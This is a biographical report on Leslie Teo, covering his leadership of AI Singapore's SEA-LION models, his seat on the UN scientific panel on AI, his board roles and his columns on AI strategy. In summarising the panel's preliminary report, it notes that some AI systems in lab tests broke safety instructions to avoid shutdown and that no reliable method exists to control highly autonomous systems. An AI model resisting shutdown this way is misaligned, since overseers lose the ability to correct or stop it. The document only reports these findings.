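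The other weakness is that the continued pre-training text had no dedicated Filipino component. The post-training examples did include Filipino, and Filipino scores rose by 6.3 points in the smaller model and 4.1 in the larger. AI Singapore attributes these gains mainly to what the models learned from other languages. More Filipino text might raise the scores further, and adding it should be easier than replacing a tokeniser.

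### Teo's part in the work

The United Nations profile describes Teo as leading SEA-LION, and other institutional evidence supports this. Version 4.8 appeared under the name of AI Singapore's AI Products department, which he heads. He has also publicly explained the project's aims and changes in method.

Teo was listed last among the authors in 2025, the place computer scientists usually give the senior person responsible for a project. In 2026 he was one of 41 contributors listed alphabetically, so his place in the list means nothing. Both lists are consistent with a director who sets the direction, finds partners and answers for the results. Neither shows who chose the training data, wrote the code or designed the tests, so no particular technical decision can be credited to him.

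The 2026 list gives his name as "Teo Eng Sipp Leslie", exactly as the Belgian financial regulator's register does. This is strong evidence that the head of SEA-LION and the director of Sofina are the same person.

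## The UN panel, boards and public writing

In its profile of Teo as a member of the scientific panel on AI, the United Nations mentions SEA-LION first and his time as GIC's chief economist second. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 by resolution 79/325. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026, for a term ending on 11 February 2029.

### How the United Nations chose the panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Guterres then proposed the experts to the General Assembly.

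About one in 65 of the roughly 2,600 candidates got a seat. The UN also wanted variety, and Guterres described the panel as geographically diverse and gender-balanced, so the selection rate doesn't show how Teo ranked against the other candidates.

The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Southeast Asia has two members, Teo and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most of the others are university researchers, and several work for technology companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Of the 40 UN profiles, only Teo's mentions economics. Guterres gave no reasons for individual choices in his statement, but Teo's background may have helped him get selected.

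The panel assesses evidence and has no regulatory role, according to *AI explained*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). Its mandate is to record what scientists agree and disagree about, in a way that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It could, for example, report how much worse language models perform in Burmese than in English, and what researchers have learned about narrowing the gap. Governments would still decide whether to pay for a regional model.

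Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Teo doesn't speak for Singapore's government, even though the membership list puts "Singapore" beside his name. The distinction matters in his case because public money funds AI Singapore. He still has a professional interest in some of the questions before the panel, as do the members who work for AI companies.

### The preliminary report

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, and Guterres introduced it in New York with the two co-chairs (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The findings were to go to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where UN member states discuss how to manage the technology. In its press release for the launch, the United Nations (2026) said that more than 30 panel members would attend but did not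 name them. It also promised shorter thematic briefs and a first comprehensive report in 2027, which falls within Teo's term.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI is advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern it. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, leading systems would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing tasks of three to eight hours within a year.

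This speed creates what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel also reports that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel's findings on who builds AI are the closest to Teo's own work. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. According to the panel, most UN member states therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs. The panel also says that AI still lacks strong performance across languages and cultures.

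SEA-LION illustrates both problems, since AI Singapore adapts American and Chinese models to languages they handle less well. There is no good evidence that Teo wrote these passages, however. The report is by the whole panel, and the membership list gives only his name and country. Several colleagues could have contributed the same points. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Masakhane and works on AI for Africans, Anna Korhonen leads research on language AI at Cambridge, and Martha Palmer of the United States holds a lifetime achievement award from the Association for Computational Linguistics.

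The panel describes the report as a broad consensus and says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Teo can fairly be counted among those who broadly agree with it, but his membership doesn't show that he endorses any particular conclusion. Nor can the co-chairs' public remarks be attributed to him. Bengio was speaking under his own name when he said at the launch that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

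### Board, advisory and academic posts

Apart from his role on the UN panel, Teo currently holds two outside posts that institutional sources document. He also had three earlier advisory roles, which date from around the time he left finance.

| Post | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent director, Sofina | Since May 2023 | Sofina |
| Adjunct professor, Nanyang Technological University | Current in 2026; no start date on record | United Nations |
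| Adviser, GIC | After April 2019, due to end on 30 June 2020 | finews.asia |
| Adviser to the chief executive, Grab | From 2019; no end date on record | AI Singapore |
| Adviser, Sygnum | During his years at Grab | Sygnum |

According to his UN profile, Teo is an adjunct professor at Nanyang, a part-time teaching or advising role, and serves on "multiple boards." The profile doesn't list the boards or his school and subject at Nanyang.

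Teo sits on the board of Sofina, the Belgian investment company. According to its annual report, the board approves the accounts, the strategy and the investment policy. It met seven times in 2025 and approved plans to raise about €545 million from shareholders and €600 million from bonds. At the end of that year it had 13 directors, eight of them independent. The others were executives, had links to Sofina's main shareholder or had served for more than twelve years.

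Teo was one of five members of the audit committee at the end of 2025. The committee reviews the accounts, internal audits (including work on fraud risk and cyber security), and the value Sofina places on its holdings in unlisted companies. These companies have no share price, so Sofina has to estimate their value. One common method is to compare them with similar listed companies. If those are valued at five times their annual sales, a private company with sales of €20 million would be worth about €100 million. If the market then falls and they are valued at four times their sales, the estimate drops to €80 million, even though nothing about the private company has changed.

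Sofina's management makes the estimates under the supervision of the company's auditor. Kroll, an outside valuation firm, reviews them, and the committee then examines the result. Teo had met a similar problem at the IMF, where he co-wrote a study of the Asian crisis that dealt with how to value bank loans when there were few buyers.

### Columns on building with AI

The UN panel doesn't prescribe policy, but Teo does in his newspaper columns. In *Knowing how to use AI is no longer enough*, written for the Singapore financial daily The Business Times, he argues that Singapore should put building at the centre of its AI strategy because that is how people develop capability. His byline includes his UN title, but the recommendations are his own.

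He made a similar case in an interview published on 13 March 2026, warning that Singapore risked producing certified users of AI when it also needed builders (The Star, *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says*, 2026). An insurance clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise a claim is a user. A builder connects the model to the insurer's records, tests how often it misreads them and corrects the faults. The clerk can learn from a short course, but a builder needs practice, much of which people used to get in junior jobs. The Star reported that companies were hiring fewer junior staff as they adopted AI.

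One objection is that most companies can buy finished AI products, as they do with accounting software, and need few builders of their own. The results for SEA-LION's latest version partly support both sides. AI Singapore's further training added little in Indonesian, so a company working in that language might do well enough with an existing product. But it took people who knew how to adapt a model to achieve the large gain in Tamil.

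Teo has direct experience of this subject, but he also has a stake in it. His employer, AI Singapore, uses public money to build models and train engineers, so a strategy centred on building would favour the kind of work it does. His byline includes this affiliation.

His seat on Sofina's board also bears on what he writes about, but the byline doesn't mention it. In 2025 the board tracked AI use in Sofina's portfolio companies and reviewed the firm's plans for growth in Asia up to 2030. Teo therefore helps oversee an investor with a financial interest in how companies adopt AI, including in the region he writes about. The omission isn't evidence of misconduct, since short bylines often leave out other posts and Sofina discloses the seat in its annual report.

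The Star calls him a "top official" and one of the architects of Singapore's effort to become a global hub for AI, to which the country has committed more than S$1 billion. His biographies show that he is a senior director of a national programme, but not that he designed the wider strategy or decided how to spend the money.

### AI work for Southeast Asia

His other column for The Business Times, *The AI work that will compound for Asean*, is about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He uses "compound", an investing term for gains that build on earlier gains, to describe AI work that could benefit the region in the same way. He notes that AI is improving while its cost falls dramatically.

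Falling costs make it harder to choose what to work on, because a model that is expensive to train this year may be cheap to replace the next. Collections of text, good tests and experienced engineers tend to stay useful for longer. AI Singapore, for example, has replaced the models SEA-LION is built on several times since 2023, but it has kept and extended SEA-HELM, its tests for the region's languages.

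Teo also drew on his years in finance in a talk with Tutanon Sinthuprasith of the Thai financial group SCBX. SCB 10X wrote up the talk in December 2025. He recommended diversifying and making "a clear bet" on areas where a developer has a lasting advantage. These principles are in tension, since a small team that concentrates on one area has less to fall back on if it has chosen badly. AI Singapore has combined them by concentrating on Southeast Asian languages while building on models from several companies.

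He had explained the reason for that bet at a *Fortune* conference in Singapore in July 2024. AI models "are built on data", he said, and Southeast Asia "is not well represented in the digital space" (Austin, 2024, *AI can help bridge Southeast Asia’s 1,000 languages*). The region has more than 1,000 languages, and the first SEA-LION models covered 11. Extending the work to many of the others would be difficult because they have little online text for a model to learn from.
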